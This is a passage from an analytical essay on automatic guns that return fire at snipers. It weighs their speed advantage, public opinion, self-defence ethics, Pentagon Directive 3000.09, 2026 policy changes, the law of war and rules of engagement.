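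In each study, arming the robot saved much more time than removing the operator's decision. Suppose an unarmed robot has to call for mortar fire, which lands three minutes after the sniper's shot. An armed robot that waits for its operator returns fire after 6.8 seconds, and an automatic one after 3.8. Arming the robot therefore saves about 173 seconds, and removing the operator saves another three.

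A later Army experiment did use armed robots that waited for a person. Osborn's *Soldier-Controlled Autonomous Robots Call for Fires in Test, Attack Targets* describes four robots, built from old M113 tracked vehicles, that called for indirect fire and then attacked targets themselves when people under cover ordered them to. The comparison in Singer's quotation lacks this kind of robot. But the Army was assessing whether the technology was ready, and Osborn does not describe a test of their speed against robots that fired without orders.

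Breaking Defense's *AI & Robots Crush Foes In Army Wargame* (2019) reports that in nearly a dozen computer-simulated battles, an infantry platoon with drones and ground robots repeatedly beat forces three times its size and lost no soldiers. The estimated gain in combat power was about tenfold. These results strongly support using robots, at least in simulation, but they do not show how much of the gain would disappear if a person approved each shot.

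### Automatic aiming, smoke and cover

Some guns can already aim themselves at the source of a shot. StrategyPage describes SLATE, a French acoustic locator that works with a vehicle's remote turret, which carries a heavy machine gun or a grenade launcher. The operator can set the turret and his zoom camera to turn automatically towards the shot, and he then decides whether to open fire.

Aiming the gun automatically but leaving the decision to fire to an operator saves most of the time that automation can save. Suppose an operator with only a loudspeaker warning takes 15 seconds to find the right window and point the gun at it, and another three to decide. His bullet arrives 19.8 seconds after the sniper's shot. Automatic aiming cuts this to 6.8 seconds, and adding automatic firing cuts it to 3.8. Of the 16 seconds saved, 13 come from automatic aiming.

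An operator who is looking where the machine pointed him may trust it too much, as the crews of the Vincennes and the Patriots may have done. People also misidentify targets without a machine's help. Work cites an analysis of combat in Afghanistan that attributed about half of the civilian casualties caused by American forces to misidentification, mostly by human operators. He expects artificial intelligence to reduce these mistakes. Software that highlighted a rifle or a police uniform could help the operator during the same three seconds, which is a reason to improve the check. Such software would not help a gun that fires at the source of a sound, because that gun does not identify anyone.

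If the purpose is only to protect the patrol from a second shot, the machine need not shoot. It could launch smoke grenades automatically or tell the driver to keep going. At 80 kilometres per hour, a vehicle covers 84 metres in 3.8 seconds, so it may be behind a building before the automatic gun's bullet reaches the sniper. Smoke takes a little time to spread, and the sniper can still fire blindly through it, but he can no longer see a soldier's head to aim at it.

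These responses also tolerate errors that would be disastrous with a gun. The 15-degree accuracy that DARPA originally wanted from Boomerang would be good enough for smoke. If the shot came from a policeman, or the sound was somebody hitting metal, the patrol would lose a few smoke grenades and some visibility. Smoke on a busy road could still cause a crash, and it may block the operator's view of the window. The sniper also survives and can try again the next day, which is the main reason an army might still want a gun.

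## Why returning fire is judged differently from firing first

Unlike smoke, a gun can kill the sniper. An army that lets a machine do this without a person's decision needs a moral reason beyond the machine's speed. Shachtman hints at one when he remarks that people feel differently about a counterpunch, but we should check whether people do feel this way before asking whether they should.

### What people tell pollsters

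In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons through the polling company YouGov. According to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, 55 percent opposed the weapons, and nearly 40 percent were strongly opposed. Opposition was stronger among military personnel, veterans and their families, and strongest among active-duty troops, the people a counter-fire gun would protect. These results concern troops and autonomous weapons in general, so they don't show what officers would think of a weapon that only returns fire.

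Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, suspected that opinion depended on what the weapons were for. In an experiment, he asked some people a plain question and had others first read, for example, that the weapons would protect American troops or that they worked better than other weapons. Horowitz (2016) reported in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* that support rose significantly when the weapons seemed more necessary. He doesn't say there how much it rose, and his sample was made up of people who were easy to recruit, so it wasn't representative. Nobody in the experiment read that the weapons were worse than the alternatives.

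Protecting troops is closely related to returning fire, but a machine can also protect them by firing first. One that shoots a man as he raises his rifle protects a patrol better than one that waits for him to fire. The experiment shows that people care about their own soldiers, and that concern could lead them to support firing first just as much as returning fire.

Later experiments varied other details. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* describes one in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support similarly in all four countries, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. *Algorithmic Aversion* tested worries about accidents, who would be responsible for them, and the indignity of death by machine. Horowitz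 and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed*, argue that the stability of people's views depends on moral conviction and on whether their concern is the weapon itself or its results.

The newest survey did include a weapon described as defensive. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries to rate six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". One was a "defense system" that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". It had the lowest average rating of the six in every country, but its average fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89.

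People who objected more strongly on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions rated this system lower, by 0.17 standard deviations for each standard deviation of objection. Belief that AI benefits society was a much stronger predictor, with support 0.74 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation of belief.

The system ranked last even though its description used the word "defense". But everyone read the same description, so the survey can't show how an openly offensive machine would have scored. Jungherr and colleagues expected principled objections to count for more against an offensive machine. The description is also an odd example of defence, since the machine does not have to wait for an attack.

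To test this directly, researchers could describe the same machine to two groups, with the same error rate and the same soldiers at risk, and change only whether it fires before or after the enemy does. Until someone runs that test, Shachtman's remark is a plausible guess. Even a large difference between the groups' judgments would show only that people make the distinction, not that they are right to make it.

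### What the first shot seems to supply

One reason for treating return fire differently is that the sniper has identified himself as a fighter by shooting. In a war without uniforms, appearance is a poor guide to who is fighting. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, points out that men in many war zones carry weapons as a matter of honour, so a machine that shoots armed men will shoot some who are not fighting. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* concludes that troops who cannot tell fighters from civilians often have to hold their fire until somebody acts violently, which a machine that only returns fire is designed to do.

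An incoming shot is evidence that the shooter is hostile, but other evidence can be just as good. A clear picture of a man aiming a rifle at a patrol is better proof of hostility than a bang from a dark window. Anyone who accepts returning fire only because the incoming shot identifies the target should also accept firing first when the picture is clear enough.

Liability is a more promising reason, because it depends on what the sniper has done and not just on what the army knows. Calling him liable to force means that he has lost some of his protection by attacking, so people who use force to stop him do not wrong him. Return fire also fits an idea that Sparrow takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even violence in war must treat its target as a person, who "should be able to recognize it and identify himself as its object". Return fire meets this condition because the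 sniper knows that he is being shot at for his own attack.

But liability is personal, so it does not extend to the child beside the sniper or to a neighbour who looks out of the same window ten seconds later. It also depends on more than who fired. A householder who shoots at a patrol because he mistakes the soldiers for burglars puts them in as much danger as an insurgent does, yet few people would say that he deserves the same treatment.

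Sparrow uses Nagel's idea against autonomous weapons. He argues that if the machine decides to attack, nobody has made a decision about this particular person, and that this shows a lack of respect. He concedes that the argument is strongest if we think of the robot as doing the killing. If the robot is only a tool, the person who switched it on does the killing, and whether this is disrespectful depends largely on convention. A gun that fires at the source of every shot follows such a simple rule that it looks like a tool, and Sparrow left automatic systems such as Phalanx out of his definition of autonomous weapons. Defenders of counter-fire could use this to avoid his objection, but they would have to admit that their gun resembles a land mine triggered by sound.

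The sniper's first shot also limits when and where the gun may fire. Commanders can plan much more easily for a gun that may fire at one window for a few seconds than for one that searches a whole district for targets. Sparrow accepts that such tight limits help a great deal, and thinks that autonomous weapons may be able to tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones in combat between submarines or aircraft, where there are few civilians. A window in a city is a small area, but other people live behind it, and he doubts that machines could ethically fight insurgents or infantry in cities in the foreseeable future. The first shot also determines only when permission to fire begins, so somebody still has to decide how long it lasts.

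The last reason is that a human enemy chooses whether there will be violence. The machine shoots only if he does, so he can avoid the danger completely. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) defends the use of killer robots and holds that the crucial moral question is whether they redistribute risk fairly. If that is right, the enemy's choice matters, because it seems fair that a man who attacks a patrol should bear the risk of its reply. His neighbours, though, did not choose to attack anyone, and they get no benefit from the gun that protects the patrol.

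A sniper's choice to fire first doesn't relieve the army of responsibility for the people its counter-fire kills. Simpson and Müller compare a weapon with a bridge, which engineers build to a required level of reliability. If someone drives a seven-ton truck over a bridge built for five tons and it collapses, the driver is responsible. Similarly, if an army accepts a counter-fire gun for use in empty desert and a commander switches it on in a city, the commander is responsible for the people it kills there.

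They also argue that a single failure proves little about some technologies. If one patient hallucinates after taking a malaria drug, that case does not show whether the drug causes hallucinations at more than an acceptable rate of one in 1,000. To judge a counter-fire gun by this standard, an army would need a record of everyone the gun had shot at, including people it should not have shot at.

### Three snipers and the limits of self-defence

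None of these reasons gives a machine unlimited permission to shoot back. Self-defence and defence of others usually require that the attack be imminent, that force be necessary to stop it, and that the harm done be proportionate to the harm prevented. If a sniper has fired once at a patrol, whether these conditions are met depends partly on what he is doing when the machine is ready to fire.

If the sniper is about to fire again, the case for shooting him is good, because his next attack is imminent and his life does not outweigh the life of the soldier he is aiming at. It is less certain that shooting him is necessary, since the patrol might be able to drive behind a building or hide in smoke.

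Proportion also has to cover the people around the sniper and anyone the machine shoots by mistake. In the earlier invented example, a machine on a busy street raises 130 alarms, of which about 19 come from enemies. Suppose that automatic fire prevents one more shot by each of these enemies than fire with human approval does, and that one such shot in 20 would kill a soldier. Removing the operator then saves about one soldier. It also means firing at 112 wrong targets instead of 22, which is 90 more. If more than about one in 95 of these extra bursts kills an innocent person, removing the operator kills more innocent people than it saves soldiers. On an empty desert road the result could easily be the opposite.

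Sparrow would not let a comparison of civilian deaths settle the matter. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemies cannot excuse himself by pointing out that other soldiers kill three, and Sparrow thinks commanders who send out a machine should meet the same standard. His objection is harder to apply to accidents that involve no negligence, which happen with every weapon.

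If the sniper is running away, killing him does not protect anybody at that moment, unless he is running to another firing position. He may well attack again tomorrow, but such an attack is not imminent, and the army has a day to search for him, arrest him or change the patrol's route.

The case against shooting the sniper is clearest if he has dropped the rifle and raised his hands. If he has dropped it only to disappear into a crowd, he has not surrendered, but he is just as unable to shoot the patrol.

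Returning fire is no longer defence if the army would want the machine to fire even knowing that the sniper would never shoot at anyone again. The army is then punishing him or making an example of him. Gordon Johnson's promise that anyone who shot at American forces would die sounds like this. Punishment calls for some inquiry into who fired and whether he had an excuse, which a machine cannot carry out in a few seconds.

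Automatic return fire is hard to justify as self-defence because self-defence depends on what someone is about to do, and the machine reacts to a shot already fired. The justification therefore relies on a prediction that the shooter will fire again from the same place, but some snipers leave immediately.

### The reply from the rules of war

A soldier could fairly object that armies don't fight under the rules of self-defence. In war, combatants may attack enemy combatants who are retreating, eating or asleep. If so, the sniper's shot is only evidence that he is an enemy combatant, and that status makes it permissible to shoot him. An army that shoots him as he runs away is then attacking a retreating enemy, not punishing him.

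Even then, he is protected if he surrenders or is too badly hurt to defend himself. *Bombs, Bots* stresses that his surrender must be clear, and that a wounded man who keeps fighting remains a target. It also argues that the law judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them, so a pilot need not notice everything an infantryman would. A commander might claim the same allowance for a gun with microphones. But if the gun also has a camera, and the commander has told it to fire without using the picture, the information was available and he chose to ignore it.

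| What the sniper is doing | Self-defence | War, if he is a combatant |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing to fire again | Force allowed if nothing milder would work | Force allowed |
| Running away with his rifle | Not allowed, unless he is about to attack from elsewhere | Force allowed |
| Walking away without his rifle | Not allowed | Force allowed |
| Standing with his hands up | Not allowed | Not allowed |

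The reply that an enemy may be shot because of his status answers the objection that counter-fire is punishment, but it gives no reason to treat returning fire differently from firing first. If an enemy's status is enough to justify shooting him, an army may also shoot him before he fires, as armies constantly do. Supporters of automatic counter-fire would then have to defend machines that fire first at anyone they can identify as an enemy, or find another reason to limit the machines to return fire.

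It is also least convincing in the kind of war people proposed these machines for. Between uniformed armies, soldiers can often recognise an enemy before he fires. Where fighters dress as civilians, *Bombs, Bots* explains, troops must treat a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian, and civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The shot is then part of what permits force, and that permission can expire. A full-time insurgent probably does not become a civilian each time he puts down his rifle, but one gunshot cannot show whether the shooter is a full-time insurgent or a farmer who joined the fighting for an afternoon.

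Wood argues in *The Problem with Killer Robots* that combatant status alone never justifies force, which must also be necessary for some military purpose. An army should therefore not kill a combatant if wounding him would achieve as much. If a state regards insurgents as criminals rather than combatants, it should try to arrest them. Wood acknowledges that some lawyers read the rules of war as more permissive. Under his reading, soldiers could still usually shoot a sniper who is about to fire again, but they would have to look for alternatives if he ran.

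### When only a robot is in danger

If a sniper fires at an unmanned vehicle on an empty road, only the vehicle is in danger. Killing the sniper to save it is disproportionate, even though losing an expensive robot matters. Wood notes that the money for a replacement could have helped people elsewhere.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made this expendability part of his case for armed robots. As Sparrow summarises it, a robot can take more risks than a soldier to be surer of its target, has no fear or anger to distort its decisions, and may have better sensors. It can wait or drive closer for a better look.

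Some evidence supports the point about anger. Wood cites a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General on American troops in Iraq, in which 4 percent of soldiers and 7 percent of marines admitted harming non-combatants unnecessarily. Troops with high levels of anger were twice as likely to behave unethically, and those whose unit had suffered a casualty were between 1.5 and 2 times as likely. A squad that has just lost a man to a sniper is in this position, so it would help if whoever returned fire did not want revenge, although a gun that immediately returns fire after every shot does much the same thing as an angry soldier.

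Wood accepts Arkin's claims for the sake of argument and uses them to argue against lethal robots. If a robot can aim better than any soldier, move closer, and survive or be replaced, it hardly ever needs to kill. It could shoot an insurgent in the knee, and if killing seemed necessary, it could ask a person first. A gun that aims at a sound 400 metres away cannot pick out a knee behind a dark window, so Wood's argument does not apply to it directly. But being too inaccurate to wound rather than kill would be a strange reason to let a machine kill without approval.

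Supporters have a good answer when the robot's task is to protect soldiers nearby. If a patrol is walking beside it, the sniper's next bullet may hit a soldier, so it no longer matters that the robot is cheap. Waiting is then as dangerous as it would be if a soldier held the gun. The robot still has some options that a soldier lacks, such as driving into the line of fire, but these may not be enough to protect the patrol.

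The judgement therefore depends on who is in danger, which the machine's sensors may not show. A bullet makes the same crack passing an empty vehicle as it does passing an occupied one. A commander who took Arkin's argument seriously would at least switch off automatic fire whenever the vehicle was travelling alone. Some cases fall in between. A sniper who destroys a robot guarding a camp may expose the people asleep inside, but probably not before someone has time to look at the picture.

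Wood suggests that people could save time by giving a robot "blanket permissions" in advance to use lethal force. This may be a sensible compromise for defending against an incoming aircraft. But a blanket permission to return fire against a sniper is automatic counter-fire, because nobody looks at the window before the gun shoots.

A robot could instead ask for help only in doubtful cases. Sparrow objects that recognising a doubtful case takes the same judgement as deciding it, so if we can't trust a machine to decide, we can't trust it to ask either. This objection seems too strong for simple doubts, since software can refer every blurred picture to a person. It is serious when the picture is clear but the software misclassifies what it shows, for example by identifying a policeman who is firing at the sniper as an attacker.

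### Shooting at the rifle instead of the man

John Canning, an engineer at a US Navy weapons laboratory, wanted machines to attack weapons and humans to decide whether to attack people. The Pentagon advisory group had suggested much the same rule in 2006. Under this rule it makes no difference who fires first. A machine could destroy a missile launcher that has never been used, but a human would have to decide whether to return fire at a person.

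The rule makes the machine's task much simpler by limiting it to targets that are hard to mistake for something civilian. According to *Bombs, Bots*, most autonomous weapons in use or under development are for destroying equipment, and recognising a tank is easier than judging a person. Even under this rule, the crew inside the tank may still die.

A sniper's rifle is also a weapon, so the machine might be allowed to shoot at that. If the exposed part of the rifle is five centimetres wide, an error of one degree at 400 metres is about seven metres, or 140 times the width of the target. Even with better aim, a bullet powerful enough to wreck the rifle would very likely hit the sniper too, because his hands, shoulder and cheek are against it. An army that claimed to be aiming only at the rifle would still be shooting at the man.

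If the rule allowed machines to target weapons that people are holding, a machine could shoot anyone holding a gun, including men who carry one for honour or to guard their homes. It would also have to recognise the gun. Horowitz (2016) wrote elsewhere that robots able to tell a person holding a rifle from a person holding a stick "still seem to be on the horizon". *Bombs, Bots* now treats this as a task for object recognition, but the drone in its hypothetical example shoots some cleaners because it mistakes mops and brooms for rifles. The rule therefore has to exclude weapons that people are holding if it is to mean anything, which would allow machines to intercept shells but forbid them to return fire at snipers.

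Wood quotes Canning's description of a "dream machine" that would go up to an enemy, "physically remove the rifle from his hands", saw it in half and give him the pieces. This would be a fair way to treat a sniper who was about to fire again, and an even better way to treat a householder who had mistaken the patrol for burglars. But the machine would have to reach the shooter first. Walking 400 metres at 1.5 metres per second takes almost four and a half minutes, and most snipers would be gone by then.

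## Where military policy and the law draw the line

Canning's rule lets machines attack weapons but leaves decisions about attacking people to humans. The Pentagon made a similar distinction in 2012 in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The directive exempts some defensive machines from a special review by senior officials, but not if they target people.

The directive allows the Pentagon to deploy lethal autonomous weapons if officials first meet certain requirements. Defense One's *When May a Robot Kill?* (2023) described those requirements and corrected readers who thought the Pentagon had a hard rule against such weapons. An automatic gun that shot back at snipers would have to meet the same requirements.

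### Which guns escape the review

The first version of the Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), exempted autonomous weapons used for local defence if a human supervised them and could veto their actions, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". The weapon had to defend a base with people in it, or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft. It also had to intercept either a time-critical attack, which leaves very little time to respond, or a saturation attack, in which more missiles or shells arrive than the crew can handle. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics who want limits on military robots, presumed in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that this exemption referred to missile defence.

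Automatic fire at a sniper meets some of these conditions. A Humvee has a crew, the attack is sudden, and a soldier could be in position to switch the gun off. But the exemption does not cover it, because the gun would select a human as its target. The word "intercept" is also a problem, because a gun that fires after the bullet has arrived has not intercepted it.

The Department of Defense rewrote the directive in January 2023. The new version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), drops the phrase about humans and limits the exemption to "materiel targets", meaning equipment. It also exempts supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, told Breaking Defense that the change made it easier to develop an armed version of the robot dog Spot, though only if it defends itself against equipment, not people.

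| Gun | Senior review under the 2012 text? | Under the 2023 text? |
|---|---|---|
| Shoots down shells fired at a base with people in it, unless a person stops it | No | No |
| Shoots down drones attacking an unmanned vehicle, unless a person stops it | Yes | No |
| Aims at a sniper and fires after a person approves | No | No |
| Returns fire at a sniper unless a person stops it | Yes | Yes |
| Returns fire at a sniper with nobody watching | Yes | Yes |

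This almost reverses the distinction between firing first and returning fire. A defensive purpose exempts a supervised gun from senior review only if the target is an object. Without that review, the gun may destroy an approaching drone that has not yet hurt anyone, but may not shoot back at a sniper who has just hit a soldier.

A lawyer might argue that the exemption covers the counter-fire gun because its target is the sniper's rifle, which is equipment. This argument is harder to make under the 2012 wording, which mentions humans, but under either text the gun would still be shooting at the sniper.

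Under the directive's definitions, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous, and is exempt from the review, only if an operator has selected an individual target or a specific group, such as one particular formation of tanks. Choosing a class, such as all tanks of a certain model, is not enough. "Whoever shoots at us" is also a class, and the operator who switches on the gun does not know who will turn out to belong to it. Supporters could also argue that the gun does not select anybody, because the sniper selects himself by firing, but the definitions require an operator to make the selection.

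The same definitions seem to permit very fast return fire, because a semi-autonomous weapon may control the timing of its own fire as long as an operator has chosen the target. Suppose an operator sees a man aiming a rifle from a window, marks him on the screen and sets the gun to fire only if the man does. The gun could then shoot back without waiting for another decision, and a person would still have looked at this particular man. But somebody has to spot the sniper before he shoots, which patrols in Iraq rarely managed.

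It is doubtful whether an automatic counter-fire gun would count as supervised. Under the 2023 definition, operators must be able to stop a supervised weapon "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". In the earlier timeline, the gun fires as soon as its mount has turned, while the operator would still be deciding. He could prevent a second burst but not the first, and one burst into an occupied flat may already do unacceptable damage.

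### What the reviewers would have to approve

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before its formal development and again before it enters service. A third official must also approve it each time. This is the official responsible for research before development, and the one responsible for acquisition before the weapon enters service.

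Reviewers must verify that the design accounts for risks to people who are not targets, and that the weapon will finish each engagement within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or prompt for instructions. They also check that the planned tests are realistic and account for an enemy's countermeasures. Before the weapon is fielded, engineers must show that they can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended.

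A counter-fire gun would fit well within limits on time and area, since it shoots at one spot for a few seconds. It would do much worse at limiting risks to other people, because its microphones cannot detect them and an enemy could learn to draw its fire onto them.

The weapon must also allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". An officer could claim that he exercised his judgement when he switched on the gun that morning, and a sceptical reviewer could object that the officer had never seen the window it fired at. Both positions are consistent with the ordinary meaning of "appropriate".

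Adding firing software to a CROWS, the standard remote gun, would still require the review, because the directive covers modifications of existing weapons. Weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes must also go through the review. That would apply to robots like the ones the Army requested in 2007, which were to wait for human approval but have full autonomy as an option.

The 2012 directive prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles from choosing their own targets when they lost contact with their operators. The 2023 policy does not include this prohibition, but a robot designed to keep choosing targets after an enemy cut its radio link would have an autonomous mode, so it would still need the review.

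In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. A counter-fire gun could realistically get such a waiver, because armies buy this sort of equipment in a hurry, as the Pentagon did with Boomerang. The 2012 waiver clause excluded the legal review, so nobody could skip it. The 2023 clause contains no such exclusion, although another paragraph requires legal reviews. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers and make the reviews transparent. Without transparency, the public might not learn that the Pentagon had approved an automatic counter-fire gun until the gun had shot someone.

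### The revisions of 2026

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons may already have changed. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported on 8 June that the president was directing the armed forces to adopt AI faster. His memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story.

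The 90 days ran out in early September. At the end of that month the Pentagon had still not published a new version, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, Adevărul's Romanian summary of Washington Post reporting. Officials may have missed the deadline, or met it without publishing the text. For counter-fire, the sentence about materiel targets matters most in any new version. If officials deleted those two words, a supervised gun that shot back at people might escape senior review, although someone would still have to explain how it "intercepts" an attack.

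In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine on targeting, the procedures American forces use to decide what to fire at. It did not publish the text, but Bloomberg's reporters reviewed it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In other words, a human could veto an action but would no longer have to approve it first. The chapter also warns that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

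The chapter is a forecast and does not authorise any weapon. It includes a warning that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and a call for ethical guidelines, which the doctrine does not supply. But its reasoning is the same as in the case for automatic counter-fire, that people will be too slow, and in the reported passages the Pentagon does not limit that reasoning to returning fire. The need for speed would justify a machine that fires first just as well.

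A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is hard to reconcile with the automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot, unless the official did not count their software as AI. He may also have meant that switching on such a mode is the critical decision. In that case, whoever turned on an automatic counter-fire gun before a patrol set out would also count as a human in the loop.

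Congress may write parts of the policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence policy bill on 10 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but makes it more specific. Operators must be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene, end its attack and take manual control. The weapon must record the data and logic it used to select targets. The committee also wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

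None of the provisions that the Arms Control Association lists depends on who fired first, but some would still help in judging a counter-fire gun. The draft would create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could include a case where an operator stopped the gun from firing at a policeman. The office that would check how the weapons perform in realistic conditions may lack the staff to do so, because the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

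Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final bill, with Democrats about to take over both chambers. Without waiting for that bill, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his officials on 30 September to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, and the Army then announced plans to speed up "autonomous fires" and combat vehicles, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the project's leaders expect to nominate a commander by 7 January. These orders are good evidence that the Pentagon wants many more unmanned weapons, but only weak evidence of who will approve each shot, since a gun that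 a person operates remotely is also unmanned.

### An attack "in offence or in defence"

American soldiers must obey the law of war whatever the Pentagon's own policy is. The law's main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Returning fire is therefore an attack, and the rules that protect civilians, the wounded and people who surrender apply to it in full.

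The United States has signed but never ratified the Protocol, which mainly covers wars between states. The treaty's basic rules on attacks still bind everyone as customary law, including in wars against insurgents, though governments disagree about some details.

The same rules apply whether an army is returning fire or firing first. But being under fire changes the facts those rules depend on, such as how long soldiers have to check a target and how much they gain by shooting quickly.

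It is less clear who must take precautions when a machine returns fire. The Protocol places this duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". If each burst is a separate attack, no person decides on it. If the attack instead begins when a commander switches on the gun, he has to take precautions for every window on the patrol's route before he knows which one a sniper will use.

The Pentagon's manual on the law of war states that these duties belong to people and that the law does not require a weapon to make legal judgements. That seems right, and it makes the commander responsible for them. In a city, the commander's only safe precaution may be to leave the gun's automatic mode off.

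### A sniper in a block of flats

Suppose a gunman fires once from a third-floor window of an occupied apartment block, 400 metres from a patrol. Families live on both sides of him. The patrol's vehicle has microphones, a camera and a machine gun that can return fire by itself.

The patrol may attack the gunman but not his neighbours. The Protocol also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that soldiers cannot direct at a specific military target. A gun that relies on microphones alone could easily aim at the wrong flat or floor at this distance, so the patrol would to some extent be firing at the building. An accurate infrared camera would greatly reduce this problem.

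The people who decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. "Feasible" means practicable at the time, taking into account both military and humanitarian needs. A soldier under fire who glances at the window and shoots may have done all he could, because he has no better way to check. The owners of an automatic gun have a better way, using a camera and an operator, but they have decided in advance not to wait for either.

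The best defence for armies that let the system fire without an operator's check is that waiting three seconds for the operator could get a soldier killed, so the check isn't feasible. That depends on how soon the gunman fires again and whether he has already left. Nobody knows either after one shot, so it is hard to argue that an army that always skips the check is taking every feasible precaution.

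Even when the target is lawful, soldiers must choose weapons and tactics that reduce the harm to civilians. Heavy machine gun bullets can go through a flat's inside walls, so soldiers may be required to fire a single rifle shot instead, or to use smoke if it would protect the patrol equally well. They must also call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. An operator who sees a woman open the curtains can hold his fire, but a gun that uses only microphones would not detect her.

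The proportionality rule prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Suppose that in the evening, when the families are at home, one burst in five kills a resident. Suppose also, as in an earlier example, that each burst prevents a shot that would have had a one in 20 chance of killing a soldier. The expected deaths are then

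residents killed per soldier saved = (1/5) / (1/20) = 4

The law sets no fixed limit on civilian deaths per soldier saved, and killing a sniper has some military value beyond preventing his next shot. Still, a commander would find it very hard to defend killing four residents for every soldier saved. If most of the families have fled and only one burst in 200 kills a resident, the figure falls to 0.1 residents per soldier saved, and the attack is much easier to justify. Somebody who knows whether the building is full has to make this judgement. They could do so in advance by setting no-fire zones, if their information is recent enough.

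A gunman who deliberately uses the families as shields breaks the law himself. The patrol still has to count them.

Article 41 protects a person who has surrendered, or whose wounds have left him unable to defend himself, as long as he does not fight on or try to escape. The protection applies if attackers recognise his condition or if, "in the circumstances", they should have recognised it. A soldier, like an automatic weapon, might be unable to recognise the condition of a gunman at a dark window 400 metres away. But if the gunman is standing on a balcony in daylight with his hands up, an army cannot excuse shooting him on the grounds that it chose a weapon that could not detect his surrender.

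The Protocol also prohibits threatening an enemy that there will be no survivors. Gordon Johnson's forecast that anyone who shot at American forces would die comes close to such a threat, although he was predicting how well the machines would work. A wounded man has a chance to be taken prisoner if the gun fires one burst and stops, but he might not if it keeps firing until nothing in the room makes a sound.

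### The rules soldiers use under fire

Rules of engagement are the orders that set out when a soldier may use force. Under the standing rules that the American Joint Chiefs issued in 2005, a commander has a right and a duty to defend his unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against American forces, and hostile intent is the threat of imminent force.

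These rules allow force against hostile intent as well as hostile acts, so a soldier who sees a man aiming a rifle at his patrol may shoot first. To recognise hostile intent, a machine would have to work out what a man with a rifle is about to do, while a bullet passing close to the vehicle is at least a physical event that a sensor can detect. An army could therefore have people judge intent and machines respond to hostile acts. This is probably the best version of the counterpunch argument that the rules can support.

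The division between hostile acts and hostile intent fails soon after the first shot. The standing rules allow troops to pursue and engage an attacker only while he continues to commit hostile acts or show hostile intent. They also require warnings when time allows, and limit the nature, duration and scope of force to what the defence needs. If the gunman fires once and then stops, the hostile act is over. To justify shooting him after that, somebody has to judge whether he intends to shoot again, and the machine was supposed to leave judgments of intent to people.

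Automatic return fire is easier to justify while the gunman keeps firing, because his hostile act is ongoing. Even then, the shooter may be a policeman firing at someone else.

A commander can use a machine to defend his unit, as ships' captains do when they switch on a gun that shoots down missiles. The right of self-defence still belongs to him and his soldiers, because the machine has no life to protect. The directive also requires anyone who authorises or operates an autonomous weapon to follow the applicable rules of engagement. So a commander can let the machine aim and even fire, but he is still answerable for whether force was necessary.

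A commander can make some judgments before switching on an automatic counter-fire gun. If the patrol is crossing an empty plain where no friendly troops or police are operating, he may reasonably decide that any incoming rifle fire is hostile, but he can't decide in advance whether a particular man will have dropped his rifle by the time the gun is ready. When a soldier shoots the wrong person, an inquiry can examine what he believed and whether the belief was reasonable. A gun has no beliefs, so the inquiry would have to examine whether the commander was reasonable to switch it on, hours earlier and perhaps several streets away.

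### The Red Cross and the European Union

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a special role in promoting the law of war, proposed much stricter rules. It recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. States would restrict the rest, for instance by allowing them only against targets that are military by nature and only where no civilians are present. People would supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off.

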